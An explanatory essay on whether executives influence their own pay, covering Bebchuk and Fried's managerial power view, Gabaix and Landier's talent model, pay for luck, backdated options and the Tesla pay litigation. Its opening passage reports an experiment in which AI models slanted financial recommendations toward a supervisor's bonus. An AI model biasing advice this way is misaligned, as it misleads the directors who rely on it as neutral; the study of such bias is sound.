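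The models were also old or small by 2026 standards. The main trials by So and Imas took place in April 2026, but the o4-mini version dated from April 2025 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024. Newer models may be better at recognizing a conflict of interest or at finding respectable reasons for what a supervisor wants, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

It also doesn't compare the models with people. A finance manager who reports to the chief executive may favor him more than any of these models did, since he can promote or fire her. The models had nothing to gain or lose, so this differs from an AI system influencing its own evaluation. If a company replaced such a manager with an AI system, the advice might become more balanced. The danger is that directors might trust the system more than they would have trusted her, because they know whom she works for and may assume that software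 is neutral.

An explicit warning seems to reduce the problem. In a test with four models, So and Imas added an instruction stating that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation, and the extra cutting fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. Asking the models to identify any conflicts themselves had a smaller and less certain effect, and asking them to consider all stakeholders had almost no effect. Whoever writes the explicit warning must already know where the conflict is, and a board that gets its information from the chief executive may not know.

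## Do executives influence their own pay?

American companies have to publish what they pay their chief executives, so pay is the easiest place to look for executives' influence over their boards. *Managerial Power and Rent Extraction in the Design of Executive Compensation* (Bebchuk, Fried and Walker, 2002) was the first full statement of the managerial power approach, which holds that executives use their influence over boards to increase their own pay. The main rival account is that companies compete for a few very able managers and have to pay the market price.

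### Why directors might agree to overpay

The chief executive has a say in who stays on the board and can influence directors' fees and perks, so directors have a reason not to fight him over pay. Bebchuk and Fried argue that a reputation for haggling would not help directors win seats at other companies either, because chief executives there also have a say in who is nominated.

Directors gain little by resisting excess executive pay. A director who owns 0.01 percent of the shares and saves the company $5 million is $500 better off. Directors also have to rely on information from the company's personnel staff and pay consultants, who have their own reasons to please the chief executive.

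Directors have reasons to be generous even when they hire an executive from outside. They know that the candidate will soon be a colleague with influence over their seats. A generous offer costs them almost nothing personally, while a breakdown in the talks would embarrass them and force them to restart the search. Some economists object that a board owes an outside candidate nothing and can bargain freely, and Bebchuk and Fried accept that these talks come closer to an arm's-length bargain.

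Market forces limit executive pay only loosely. In the late 1990s, hostile bidders paid an average of 40 percent above the market price. If a company would be worth $10 billion under good management, a bidder paying that premium will lose money unless the market value is below about $7.1 billion. Managers can therefore take a lot before a takeover becomes likely.

If Bebchuk and Fried are right, chief executives with more power should be paid more. They cite studies that found pay to be 20 to 40 percent higher where the chief executive also chaired the board. Where the largest outside shareholder's percentage stake was twice as big, pay other than salary was 12 to 14 percent lower. Pay was also lower where institutions with no other business with the company held more of its shares, but higher where institutions that did have such business, such as managing its pension fund, held more. The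 difference between the two kinds of institution is hard to explain by the chief executive's ability. Ability could more easily explain the higher pay of chief executives who chair the board, because boards may make their best chief executives chairmen. The higher pay under co-opted boards could also reflect either power or ability.

### Outrage and disguise

Bebchuk and colleagues see outrage as the main limit on pay. It can embarrass directors and managers, damage their reputations, and lose them shareholders' support if a rival tries to take control. Bebchuk and Fried cite a study which found that chief executives whose pay attracted bad press between 1992 and 1994 received relatively small raises in later years, and that their pay became more sensitive to results. Another study found that chief executives whose pay was the target of shareholder resolutions in the 1990s had their annual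 pay cut by $2.7 million over the next two years. Some of this may have happened anyway, since critics tend to target unusually high pay, which is likely to be followed by lower pay.

Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2023), in *CEO Compensation*, surveyed directors and investors in Britain and found that 67 percent of directors would sacrifice shareholder value to avoid a controversy over the chief executive's pay. The directors said this pressure made them pay less than they otherwise would. The survey supports the idea that outrage limits pay, but it does not show that directors overpay up to that limit. Directors who did so might not admit or realize it.

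Because outrage depends on what outsiders notice, executives have a reason to prefer pay that is hard to see. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned the practice, more than three-quarters of the 1,500 largest American companies lent money to their executives. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, lent its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, over $400 million at 2.15 percent interest when he would have paid more than 5 percent elsewhere. On a balance of $400 million, the difference is worth at least $11 million a year. WorldCom's published pay tables omitted this benefit because the company treated 2.15 percent as the market rate. The loans attracted no public attention until WorldCom's accounting scandal.

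Similarly, companies had to mention retirement benefits in their filings, but the rules at the time did not require them to give a dollar value for what an executive would receive after leaving.

Boards also gave departing chief executives money their contracts did not require. When Jill Barad resigned under pressure from the toymaker Mattel, she was already entitled to a $26.4 million termination payment and a pension of more than $700,000 a year. On top of this, the board forgave a $4.2 million loan, gave her $3.3 million to cover the taxes on another forgiven loan, and let her keep stock options she would otherwise have lost. Bebchuk and Fried accept that such gifts can still be worth the money if loyal directors would not otherwise vote to remove a failing chief executive, but shareholders are then paying for the executive's influence over the board.

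Disguised pay can also cost shareholders more than the pay itself. Suppose a $10 billion company overpays its chief executive by $10 million, or 0.1 percent of the company's value. If the form of the pay gives him little reason to work well, and the company is worth 1 percent less as a result, shareholders lose another $100 million. Bebchuk and colleagues suspect that such weak incentives are the largest cost of managerial power.

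### Consultants and comparison companies

Most large companies hire consultants to advise on executive pay. When Bebchuk and Fried were writing, the company's personnel department, which reported to the chief executive, usually chose the consultant. The consulting firm often had larger contracts with the same company and could lose them by recommending a pay cut. The NYSE has since removed the most obvious conflict by allowing only the compensation committee to hire these consultants.

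Consultants can also choose which comparisons to present. Bebchuk and Fried describe consultants who recommended a raise after a good year because pay should reflect performance, but pointed to pay at similar companies after a bad year. A study of 100 large companies found that most compared their chief executive's pay with a peer group (a set of comparison companies) and set it at or above the median.

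If enough boards set pay above the median, pay can rise without any improvement in management. Suppose every board in an industry sets pay 5 percent above last year's median, which doesn't look unreasonable for any single board. The median will rise by 5 percent a year and be 63 percent higher after ten years.

But an honest board would also use peer groups to find out the market price, just as a house seller looks at what similar houses sold for. A board that thinks its chief executive is better than average would have good reason to pay more than the median, although not every board can be right about this. The evidence in Bebchuk and Fried's review shows how companies justified their pay decisions, but not what they would have paid without consultants or peer groups.

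### Pay for luck

A chief executive has no control over the price of crude oil, so a board that wants to motivate him has no reason to reward him when it rises. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, used this to test whether boards pay for performance or just for good results. They write a company's performance p as

p = a + δo + u,

where a is the effect of the chief executive's actions, o is luck that everyone can observe, such as the oil price, δ is how strongly it affects the company, and u is luck that nobody can separate from his work. In the simplest version of optimal contracting, pay should depend on p − δo. Including the oil price would make his pay riskier without giving him any more reason to work, and he would want extra money for the risk.

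They began with 50 of the largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. They estimated how much of the change in each company's performance came from the oil price, then measured how pay responded to that part alone. They repeated the test on a sample drawn from 792 large companies in many industries between 1984 and 1991, using two other kinds of luck: exchange-rate changes, which affect competition from imports, and the average performance of the rest of the company's industry.

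The table gives the percentage rise in the chief executive's total pay.

| Source of luck | One-point rise in accounting return: any cause | One-point rise in accounting return: luck | 1 percent rise in shareholder wealth: any cause | 1 percent rise in shareholder wealth: luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Exchange rates | 2.4 | 4.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Industry performance | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

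These figures show that boards removed little or none of the luck from executives' pay. Salaries and bonuses, which boards can adjust every year, responded to luck as much as total pay did. The figures do not show that boards reward luck more than skill, because the estimates for luck are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the figure of 2.2 runs from about 0.1 to 4.2. The figures also leave out changes in the value of stock options that executives already held. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so its value rises with the share price whatever the cause. Companies could have tied the purchase price to an industry index instead, but in 2001 only about 5 percent of the 250 largest used any option that filtered out some of the luck, according to Bebchuk and Fried.

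*As Luck Would Have It*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes more recent research that found the same pattern in oil. A 10 percent rise in oil prices raised executives' pay at energy companies by 2 percent. *Are Energy Executives Rewarded for Luck?* adds that the effect was larger where more insiders sat on the board, and that pay rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they went down.

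#### Is it a sign of influence?

Pay for luck has several innocent explanations. One is that an oil executive may be worth more to other companies when oil is expensive, so his own company has to pay more to keep him. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by looking at how often chief executives changed jobs. If competition for managers were the cause, pay for luck should have been greatest in industries with the most turnover. They found that it was smallest there by accounting measures and unrelated to turnover by share-price measures. But the threat of leaving can raise pay even if few executives leave.

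Boards may instead want to reward executives for foreseeing a change in prices. This would justify paying more to those who prepared for it better than their competitors, but it does not explain why the average oil executive got a raise.

Boards may also just be bad at separating luck from skill. They seem to fire chief executives for industry downturns too, which supports this explanation because no chief executive would use their influence to get fired.

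Bertrand and Mullainathan's best evidence for influence comes from comparing companies with different owners. Each additional director who held at least 5 percent of the shares reduced pay for luck by 33 percent on the accounting measure and by 23 percent on the share-price measure, though the second result could have been due to chance. Such shareholders made little difference to how strongly pay responded to performance in general. At companies with no large shareholder on the board, pay for luck was about 35 percent greater for a chief executive with nine years in office than for a new one. Pay for luck did not increase with tenure at companies that had a large shareholder on the board.

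If luck were impossible to filter out, or if paying for it were good policy, large shareholders should have made no difference. But the comparison is only suggestive, as Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge, because companies with a large shareholder on the board may differ in other ways. Results for other signs of weak oversight, such as a large board, were less consistent.

### Backdated options

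Most stock options let an executive buy shares at the market price on the day the company grants the option. If a board decides on a grant when the share price is $40 but dates the paperwork three weeks earlier, when the price was $30, an option on 100,000 shares is immediately worth at least $1 million. A company could openly grant an option at $30, but it would then have to report an expense and would lose tax advantages. Backdating gives the executive the same benefit while the company claims to have granted an ordinary option.

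Researchers first noticed that share prices tended to rise just after companies granted options. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* recounts Yermack's 1997 study of 620 grants, in which shares beat expectations by more than 2 percent over the next 50 trading days. Yermack concluded that executives arranged to receive options just before good news. In 2005 the economist Erik Lie challenged this explanation in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards*. Share prices fell before the grants and rose afterward, and part of this pattern came from movements of the whole stock market. Executives may know when their own company will announce good news, but they are unlikely to know when the market will turn, so someone had probably chosen the grant dates afterward.

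Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common this was from 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. For each grant, they compared the share return in the 20 trading days after the official date with the return in the 20 days before. If nobody had manipulated the dates, the later return should have been lower about half the time. Suppose a fraction p of grants were manipulated, and that the later return was always higher for these. The later return would then be lower for a fraction q = 0.5(1 − p) of all grants, which gives

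p = 1 − 2q.

The later return was lower for about 43 percent of grants, so Heron and Lie estimated that 13.6 percent of all grants were manipulated. They also estimated that 29.2 percent of companies had manipulated at least one grant to a top executive.

The method could count other things as backdating, such as a habit of granting options after the share price has fallen. Heron and Lie checked this using grants that companies reported to the regulator within a day, which could not have been backdated by more than a day. The estimated rate for these was 0.3 percent. For grants at the market price with no regular annual date, the rate fell from 23 percent to 10 percent after August 2002, when a new rule required executives to report grants within two business days. After the rule, the rate was 7 percent for such grants reported on time and 19.9 percent for those reported late.

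Faster reporting reduced favorable timing but did not end it. *Stock Option Grants* found that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an investor who bought shares after an executive grant could earn an abnormal return of 6 percent within 30 days. That return fell to 2.4 percent after the Act and to 1.2 percent after new pay disclosure rules in 2006. After 2006, executives' grants still showed favorable timing, but directors' grants no longer did.

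Backdating is the clearest evidence that companies disguised pay, but it is less clear that executives received more than they would have if they had been paid openly. A board might have backdated options to give an executive the market rate without reporting the full expense, and cut the rest of his pay to match. Heron and Lie found that backdating was most common at small companies, technology companies and companies with volatile share prices, many of which may have competed hard for staff.

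*Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors* (Bebchuk, Grinstein and Peyer, 2010) offers some evidence against this explanation, from option grants dated on the day of the month with the lowest share price. Chief executives who received these grants also had higher pay from other sources, so their boards do not seem to have reduced that other pay to compensate. The grants were more common where independent directors did not have a majority and where the chief executive had served for a long time. Some independent directors also received well-timed options, which would have made them less likely to object.

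### The market for talent

Gabaix and Landier (2008) argue in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* that competition for talent can explain the rise in pay without any failure by boards. They reason that a good decision is worth more at a bigger company. If one manager can increase a company's value by 0.1 percent more than another, she is worth an extra $1 million at a $1 billion company and $100 million at a $100 billion company. The largest company will therefore outbid the others for the best manager, the second largest will get the second best, and so on.

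Number the companies by size and the managers by talent, starting from the top. S(n) is the size of company n, T(n) the talent of manager n, and w(n) that manager's pay. In equilibrium, the extra pay for a slightly better manager must equal what she would add at the company choosing between the two:

w′(n) = C × S(n)^γ × T′(n).

C is how much talent matters to a company's value, and γ is how quickly the value of talent grows with company size. If γ is 1, talent is worth twice as much at a company twice as large. To find the level of pay, Gabaix and Landier add up these differences from the least talented manager to manager n.

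This requires knowing how company size and talent change from one rank to the next. Company sizes roughly follow S(n) = A × n^(−α), with α close to 1, so the tenth largest company is about a tenth the size of the largest. Nobody can measure the talent gaps directly, but a result from the statistics of extreme values states that for almost any common distribution, the gaps near the top approximately follow T′(n) = −B × n^(β−1). A and B are constants, and β describes how the gaps change with rank. The result for large companies is

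w(n) = D × S(n*)^(β/α) × S(n)^(γ−β/α).

In words, a chief executive's pay depends on the size of his own company and on the size of a typical large company, n*, for which Gabaix and Landier use the 250th largest. D depends on how scarce talent is and how much it matters. Their estimates of α = 1, β = 2/3 and γ = 1 simplify the equation to

pay = D × (size of the typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of his own company)^(1/3).

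In a given year, a company eight times as large as another should pay its chief executive twice as much. But if every company becomes six times as large, pay should also rise sixfold, since 6^(2/3) × 6^(1/3) = 6. Between 1980 and 2003, the average market value of the 500 largest American companies and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold after inflation.

In the model, very high pay can be the market price of a manager who is only slightly better than others. If the 250th-largest company had replaced its chief executive with the best one in the country for a year at the same salary, its value would have risen by 0.016 percent, or about $4 million for a company worth $25 billion. But the model implies that the best chief executive earned about $44 million more than the 250th, so the company would have had no reason to hire him.

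#### How well it fits

For the 1,000 largest companies between 1992 and 2004, a 1 percent increase in a company's own size raised pay by 0.37 percent, and a 1 percent increase in the size of the 250th-largest company raised it by 0.72 percent. The model predicts that these figures add up to 1 if γ = 1. They add up to 1.09, and the difference could be due to chance. Weaker shareholder rights and stronger takeover defenses also raised pay, but a deterioration of two standard deviations in an index of these arrangements raised it by only about 11 percent. For managerial power to explain the entire rise in pay since 1980, the average chief executive would have to be taking about 80 percent of his pay as rent, which Gabaix and Landier find implausible.

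The years after the original study provided a new test of its model. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that company values fell by 17 percent between 2007 and 2009 and pay fell by 28 percent. Over the next two years, values rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. These changes are better evidence for the model than the original match, because the model already existed when they happened.

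The managerial power approach also predicts that pay will follow the stock market. Bebchuk and Fried argued that rising share prices in the 1990s gave boards an excuse for large raises and made shareholders less likely to object. They did not claim that executives had become more powerful. Investors' enthusiasm for stock options also let executives collect them without giving up cash. By this account, outrage would have returned and pay would have dropped when the market fell. The close match between pay and company value therefore cannot settle the argument.

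Pay at other kinds of employer is more useful evidence. Gabaix and Landier cite Kaplan and Rauh's finding that pay rose for top earners generally, not just for chief executives. The boards of large listed companies do not set the pay of fund managers and venture capitalists, so weakness in those boards cannot directly explain why that pay rose. In Gabaix and Landier's model, these industries also compete with companies for the same people. If the model added one new investment fund for every two existing companies, with the same range of sizes, a company would have to pay 50 percent more to keep its current chief executive.

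#### When a few companies overpay

The two accounts can be combined. Gabaix and Landier modeled what would happen if a tenth of companies decided to pay twice as much as others of the same size, perhaps because their boards were weak. Other companies would have to raise pay or lose their managers, and pay would roughly double everywhere. If a tenth instead decided to pay half as much, pay would fall by only 9 percent.

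This weakens one of the strongest arguments against managerial power. Most researchers measure the effect of weak boards by comparing pay at companies with weak and strong boards. If weak boards also push up the market price, companies with strong boards will pay more too, and the comparison will miss most of the effect. Gabaix and Landier calculate how large this market-wide effect could be, but do not claim that it happened.

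### A direct challenge to managerial power

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Executive Compensation* summarizes a study by Martijn Cremers, Saura Masconale and Simone Sepe, who think the managerial power approach fails on both theory and evidence. They object that it ignores competition for managers and treats employment as a single bargain, although chief executives usually stay for several years. The prospect of high pay later can give chief executives a reason to protect the company's long-term value, because they would lose that pay if dismissed.

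Cremers and his coauthors found that adopting takeover defenses did not significantly change the level or form of pay. This conflicts with a study cited by Bebchuk and Fried, in which 129 companies that adopted defenses between 1979 and 1987 already paid above the market rate and then raised pay further above it. Cremers and his coauthors also found that pay was higher where competition for managers was stronger, and that companies with higher pay were worth more. The last result is weak evidence that high pay is good for shareholders, since a company that expects to do well can afford to pay more.

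To address this, they looked at an accounting rule introduced in 2005. Before the rule, companies could grant most options without reporting an expense. The rule ended this advantage over restricted stock (shares that an executive can sell only after meeting certain conditions). The more a company replaced options with restricted stock over the next two years, the more its value rose.

Cremers and his coauthors conclude that pressure from markets and shareholders had led companies to use too many options. The result fits the managerial power approach at least as well. Bebchuk and Fried had argued that executives favored options partly because outsiders underestimated their cost. If so, shareholders should gain when a company has to report that cost and switches to other forms of pay. Directors may also have underestimated the cost themselves and granted too many options without any pressure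 from executives.

### What the two accounts explain badly

The talent account does not fit the years before 1970 well. Large American companies grew a great deal between 1936 and 1970, but their executives' pay hardly changed. Gabaix and Landier suggest that companies may have promoted from within and seldom hired one another's managers, or that unions and social norms held pay down. These explanations are reasonable but are not part of the model. Pay in Japan did not keep up with company values in the 1980s either. Across 17 countries, pay rose with the size of large companies only about half as steeply as the model predicts, although the data were poor.

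Competition for talent also explains the amount of pay much better than its form. Companies can compete for talent without offering cheap loans that fail to appear in pay tables, or options with false dates. Competition does not fully explain pay for luck either. In the model, a manager's pay depends on his talent and on the total value of the companies competing for him. If oil executives can work in any industry, a rise in the oil price should hardly affect the pay of those who stay where they are. If they can work only in oil, their pay should rise in proportion to the value of oil companies. Their actual raises were about a third of that.

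The managerial power approach is weakest at explaining when pay rises and how much of it is rent. Pay rose as boards became more independent, but the simplest version of the approach predicts that it would fall. Supporters can explain the rise by changes in outrage, but researchers rarely measure outrage separately from pay, so almost any rise or fall could be made to fit. The approach also does not estimate what an executive would have earned in a fair bargain. Without that estimate, a study can show that influence raised pay at some companies, but not how much of the average pay package is rent.

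The evidence that executives influence their own pay is strongest where pay varies with oversight or where companies made a deliberate effort to hide it. Competition for talent better explains why chief executives of very large companies earn so much more than they did in 1980. Both explanations can be true. A company can pay close to the market price for most of a package and still give its chief executive several million dollars that a more demanding board would have refused.

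### Shareholder votes on pay

If directors will not bargain hard, shareholders could be given more say. Since 2011, most listed American companies have had to hold regular "say-on-pay" votes, in which shareholders approve or reject the executives' pay. The vote does not bind the board, so it works mainly by embarrassing directors, as the outrage argument suggests it could.

*Say Pays!* (Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, 2016) compares companies where a proposal to give shareholders a vote on executive pay, known as say-on-pay, narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed. The result of such a close vote is nearly a matter of chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Adopting say-on-pay raised a company's market value by about 5 percent and improved its later profitability, but had little effect on the amount or form of executive pay.

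Cuñat and colleagues suggest that the vote acts as a regular vote of confidence in the chief executive, who may work harder to avoid losing it even if his pay stays the same. Shareholders would then gain more from better management than from lower pay, which fits Bebchuk and colleagues' view that excess pay is not the largest cost of a weak board. The results come from companies whose shareholders were almost evenly divided over whether they wanted the vote, so a law that imposes the vote on every company may do less, particularly where shareholders already approve of how the company is run.

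## What did the Tesla pay case reveal about an executive's hold over a board?

Outsiders seldom see a board negotiate with its chief executive, so most researchers infer the executive's influence from pay, dismissals and share prices. A lawsuit over the pay of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, exposed one such negotiation. Richard Tornetta, a Tesla shareholder, sued Musk and the directors in 2018 on the company's behalf. The trial in November 2022 produced 1,704 exhibits, including emails, draft documents and committee slides. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, found that Musk had controlled the process from start to finish, and she canceled the award (McCormick, 2024). The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025 without deciding whether Musk had controlled the process.

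### The award

Tesla's board approved the award in January 2018. It offered Musk stock options in twelve tranches, each covering 1 percent of Tesla's shares at the time. He would earn the first only if Tesla's market value, then a little over $50 billion, reached $100 billion, and another for each further $50 billion, up to $650 billion. Each tranche also required Tesla to meet a target for revenue or adjusted profit. If Tesla met every target, the award would be worth up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median package at comparable companies.

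Musk already owned 21.9 percent of Tesla, so a $600 billion rise in the company's value would add about $131 billion to his stake, not counting any new shares. A slide for the compensation committee's August 2017 meeting included the question of whether he needed more pay at all, given what he owned. McCormick found no evidence that any director discussed the question.

### The people on Tesla's side

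Musk and his brother Kimbal, also a director, did not vote on the award, and a third director was on leave. That left six directors to vote. McCormick described their ties to Musk as follows.

| Director | Role | Ties to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Chaired the compensation committee | Had known him for over 15 years; his firm invested tens of millions of dollars in Musk's companies |
| Antonio Gracias | Committee member | Close friend who took family vacations with him and once lent him $1 million; held Tesla stock worth about $1 billion in 2021 |
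| Robyn Denholm | Committee member | No personal tie; later made $280 million from some of her director's options |
| Brad Buss | Committee member | No personal tie; owed about 44 percent of his wealth to Musk's companies |
| James Murdoch | Other director | Friend who had vacationed with him before joining the board |
| Linda Johnson Rice | Other director | Joined on the recommendation of Gracias, her friend |

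Ehrenpreis and Gracias joined the working group that developed the award. The committee made attendance optional for Denholm and Buss, the two members with weaker ties to Musk. Todd Maron, Tesla's general counsel and previously Musk's divorce lawyer, carried messages between Musk and the committee and often prompted it to act.

The usual measure of co-option would be misleading for this board. It would count Denholm and Buss, who had no friendship with Musk, as co-opted, but not Ehrenpreis and Gracias, because they became directors in 2007, when Musk was chairman but not yet chief executive. The measure may work well as an average over thousands of companies, but it is a poor guide to a particular director's loyalty.

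### Who set the terms and the pace

Musk proposed the basic design himself in a phone call with Ehrenpreis on April 9, 2017. He suggested fifteen tranches, each giving him 1 percent of the shares for $50 billion of growth. Tesla's staff began modeling his proposal the next day. The committee did not discuss the award until June 23. It saw no terms at that meeting, yet it was scheduled to approve the award in July. When the committee's pay consultant asked for more time, Ehrenpreis refused.

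The timetable then slipped by about two months. Ehrenpreis testified that the work was too complex for the original schedule. Maron and two of the lawyers who reported to him could not explain the delay, and McCormick concluded that Musk had either asked for it or stopped pushing. Musk asked for another pause at the end of July, while Tesla struggled to produce its Model 3, and revived the plan in November. He changed the timetable or the terms shortly before six of the ten board and committee meetings that dealt with the award.

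The directors did not bargain over the size of Musk's award. His first proposal would have given him about 25.2 million shares. In November he asked for what he thought was less, but his new formula came to 29 million. When Maron told him, he cut the request to 20.9 million, which he described at trial as "negotiating against myself". The final award covered 20.3 million shares, 3 percent fewer than his last request, and required $100 billion more growth. The defendants called this a concession, but McCormick found that it came about because the board preferred a simpler way of counting shares. Ehrenpreis testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things".

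Musk's restraint does not fit the picture of an executive taking all he can get. McCormick also rejected some of Tornetta's evidence, including a claim that Musk had pressured the board by hinting that he might leave. But if only the chief executive lowers his proposed pay, the board isn't limiting it.

Two other terms show how little the directors asked for. The agenda for a September 2017 call with Musk raised the possibility of requiring some commitment to Tesla, since he was also running SpaceX. Nobody on the call mentioned a commitment of time, and Musk testified that doing so would have been "silly". The directors did require him to hold his shares for five years after exercising the options. This gave him a reason to care about Tesla's long-term value, but McCormick found that they chose it partly to reduce the cost Tesla had to publish. The consultant had estimated that a five-year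 restriction would lower the reported value by 22 percent, from $3.3 billion to about $2.6 billion.

### What shareholders were told

Tesla made the award conditional on a vote of shareholders other than the Musk brothers, and 73 percent of the votes cast in March 2018 were in favor. McCormick gave the vote little weight because Tesla had misinformed the voters. The proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, described key directors as independent. Early drafts had described the April 9 phone call and Musk's proposal, but the final version left both out, so shareholders could not tell that he had first proposed the terms.

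The vote mattered because it could have changed who had the burden of proof. Judges normally leave pay to the directors under the business judgment rule. When a company makes a deal with a shareholder who controls it, Delaware judges have instead asked whether the process and price were "entirely fair", and the defendants usually have to prove that they were. An informed vote of the other shareholders would have shifted that burden to Tornetta. McCormick applied this test because she found that Musk controlled Tesla for this transaction. Although he owned less than a quarter of the company, she based this finding on that stake, his status as founder, chairman and chief executive, and his ties to the directors. The defendants then failed to prove that the award was fair.

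### The second vote and the reversal

Tesla put the canceled award to shareholders again in June 2024. It was recommended by a special committee of one director, whose only other member had stepped down over doubts about his independence. This time Tesla included McCormick's full opinion in the proxy statement and warned that a replacement package could bring an accounting charge of more than $25 billion. The award won a majority of the disinterested shares voted.

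In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opinion Awarding Attorney's Fees and Denying Motion to Revise the Post-Trial Opinion* (2024), McCormick refused to let this vote change the result. She held that the defendants could not create new evidence after losing a trial, and that a shareholder vote alone could not cure a deal with a controlling shareholder. She also found the second proxy statement misleading.

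On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the trial judge's remedy, which was to rescind, or cancel, Musk's pay deal. *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) explains that rescission must put both sides back where they started, and Musk, who had met the targets, could not get his six years of work back. The rise in the value of his existing shares did not count as payment, because Tesla had promised him the options on top of it. Tornetta had asked for no other remedy by the end of the trial, so the justices awarded $1 in nominal damages. The reinstated options were worth about $139 billion to $140 billion, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026).

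The justices wrote that they had "varying views on the liability determination" and did not resolve them. McCormick's findings about the board therefore remain, but without the higher court's endorsement. Mondaq describes the ruling as partly confirming those findings, but the ruling's passages on the board's conduct only summarize what she found. The justices also did not decide what effect the second vote had.

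Reports also differ on the fee for Tornetta's lawyers. They had asked for Tesla shares worth about $5.6 billion (Danitz, *Attorney fees for total victory*, 2025), and McCormick awarded $345 million. The justices cut this to four times the lodestar, which is the lawyers' hours multiplied by their hourly rates. Tesla had proposed that formula and calculated the fee as $54.5 million, which implies a lodestar of about $13.6 million. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Tesla's committee in 2017, also puts the fee at about $54.5 million. Mondaq's figure of $68 million is five times the lodestar, probably because it adds the lodestar itself to the $54.5 million. Another figure, $70.9 million, comes from a separate case about the pay of Tesla's directors (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Wins $100 Million Cut in Legal Fees in Board Pay Pact*, 2026).

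### Did Tesla overpay?

Musk's defenders have a strong case based on Tesla's results. All the options had vested by January 2023, and shareholders had gained far more than the award cost them. In Lit Daily's *Delaware High Court Hands Tesla and Musk Win in Pay Package Fight* (2026), the directors' lawyer, Chris Michel, says the directors had promised a reward for something that seemed impossible.

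The award could have benefited shareholders even if it changed Musk's behavior only a little. Suppose Tesla's value would either grow by $600 billion or not grow at all. Shareholders would pay the $55.8 billion only if it grew, so they would come out ahead if the award raised the chance of growth from 50 percent to just over 55 percent. But a smaller award might have had the same effect. McCormick noted that the defendants never explained why each tranche should be worth 1 percent of the company and made no effort to prove that the award caused the growth. Musk testified that he would have stayed at Tesla even if shareholders had rejected the plan.

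That testimony suggests that Tesla did not need the whole award to keep him, but it doesn't show how hard he would have worked there. He wanted the money to help pay for colonizing Mars, and might have given more time to SpaceX without the award. Nobody knows what he would have accepted from a board that bargained, so the size of any rent is unknown.

The two shareholder votes are also evidence for the defense, but neither shows how well-informed shareholders would have voted in 2018. Shareholders knew too little about the negotiation when they first voted. By the second vote they knew much more, but Musk had already done the work, so they could reasonably have voted to honor a promise or to avoid a quarrel with him, even if they thought the original pay package was too large.

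The case is strong evidence that directors can appear independent and still not bargain with the chief executive. It doesn't show how often this happens, because few chief executives have devised their company's strategy, own a fifth of its shares and have made their directors rich, and because lawyers take to trial only the disputes they think they can win. The case was also only about whether Musk got better terms than he should have, since Tornetta did not argue that someone else should run Tesla.

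### Changing the rules of review

Two days after McCormick's ruling, Musk announced that Tesla would hold a vote on moving its state of incorporation to Texas. Shareholders approved the move at the June 2024 meeting. A company's state of incorporation determines which law governs its directors' duties, wherever it does business, so the move put later disputes over those duties under Texas law. It did not affect the existing case, as Tesla assured the court. A chief executive who can persuade the board and shareholders to move can therefore change which judges review his future dealings with the company. A company may also have good reasons to move, such as more predictable law, and Tesla already had its headquarters in Texas.

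Delaware is also under pressure because companies could leave. In March 2025 its legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which made it easier to protect deals with controlling shareholders from legal challenge. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, by Neff, Gerber and colleagues, describes the bill as a response to disputed Court of Chancery decisions. One of these was *In re Match Group*, which had extended the entire-fairness test to more transactions, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026).

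Before the change, a controlling shareholder could avoid the test only with the approval of both an independent committee and the other shareholders. For most deals, one of the two is now enough, though a deal that takes a company private still needs both. Approval that meets the law's conditions protects directors and controlling shareholders from damages and from court orders such as rescission (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*).

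The law also narrows who counts as a controlling shareholder. Someone who has less than half the votes and no right to choose most of the board now counts as one only if they have at least a third of the votes as well as managerial power. Musk, with 21.9 percent, would not have qualified. Courts must also presume that a director is disinterested if the board has classified them as independent under stock-exchange rules, unless the plaintiff has specific facts to the contrary. These rules did not apply to Tornetta's suit, but they would make a similar suit much harder to win.

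The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected a constitutional challenge to the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, decided on February 27, 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the law does not unlawfully take away the Court of Chancery's powers and that it may apply to claims that arose before it passed. The ruling does not settle whether the law is good for shareholders. In *Open for Business*, Bell, Kristy and colleagues see this decision and the Tesla reversal as signs that Delaware is protecting its appeal to business.

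### The 2025 award and the 2026 meeting

While the appeal was pending, Tesla's board approved an interim award worth about $29 billion and then proposed a new package worth up to $1 trillion, TRT World reported. Shareholders approved the larger package on November 6, 2025. It gives Musk 423.7 million restricted shares in twelve tranches, which he earns by meeting targets for market value and operations. Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk's CEO role* reports that he had earned none of these shares by the time of the 2026 proxy statement, and that he gave up the interim award after the court reinstated the 2018 award. Tesla reported his 2025 pay as $158 billion, which assumes that he meets every target, but his realized pay for the year was zero.

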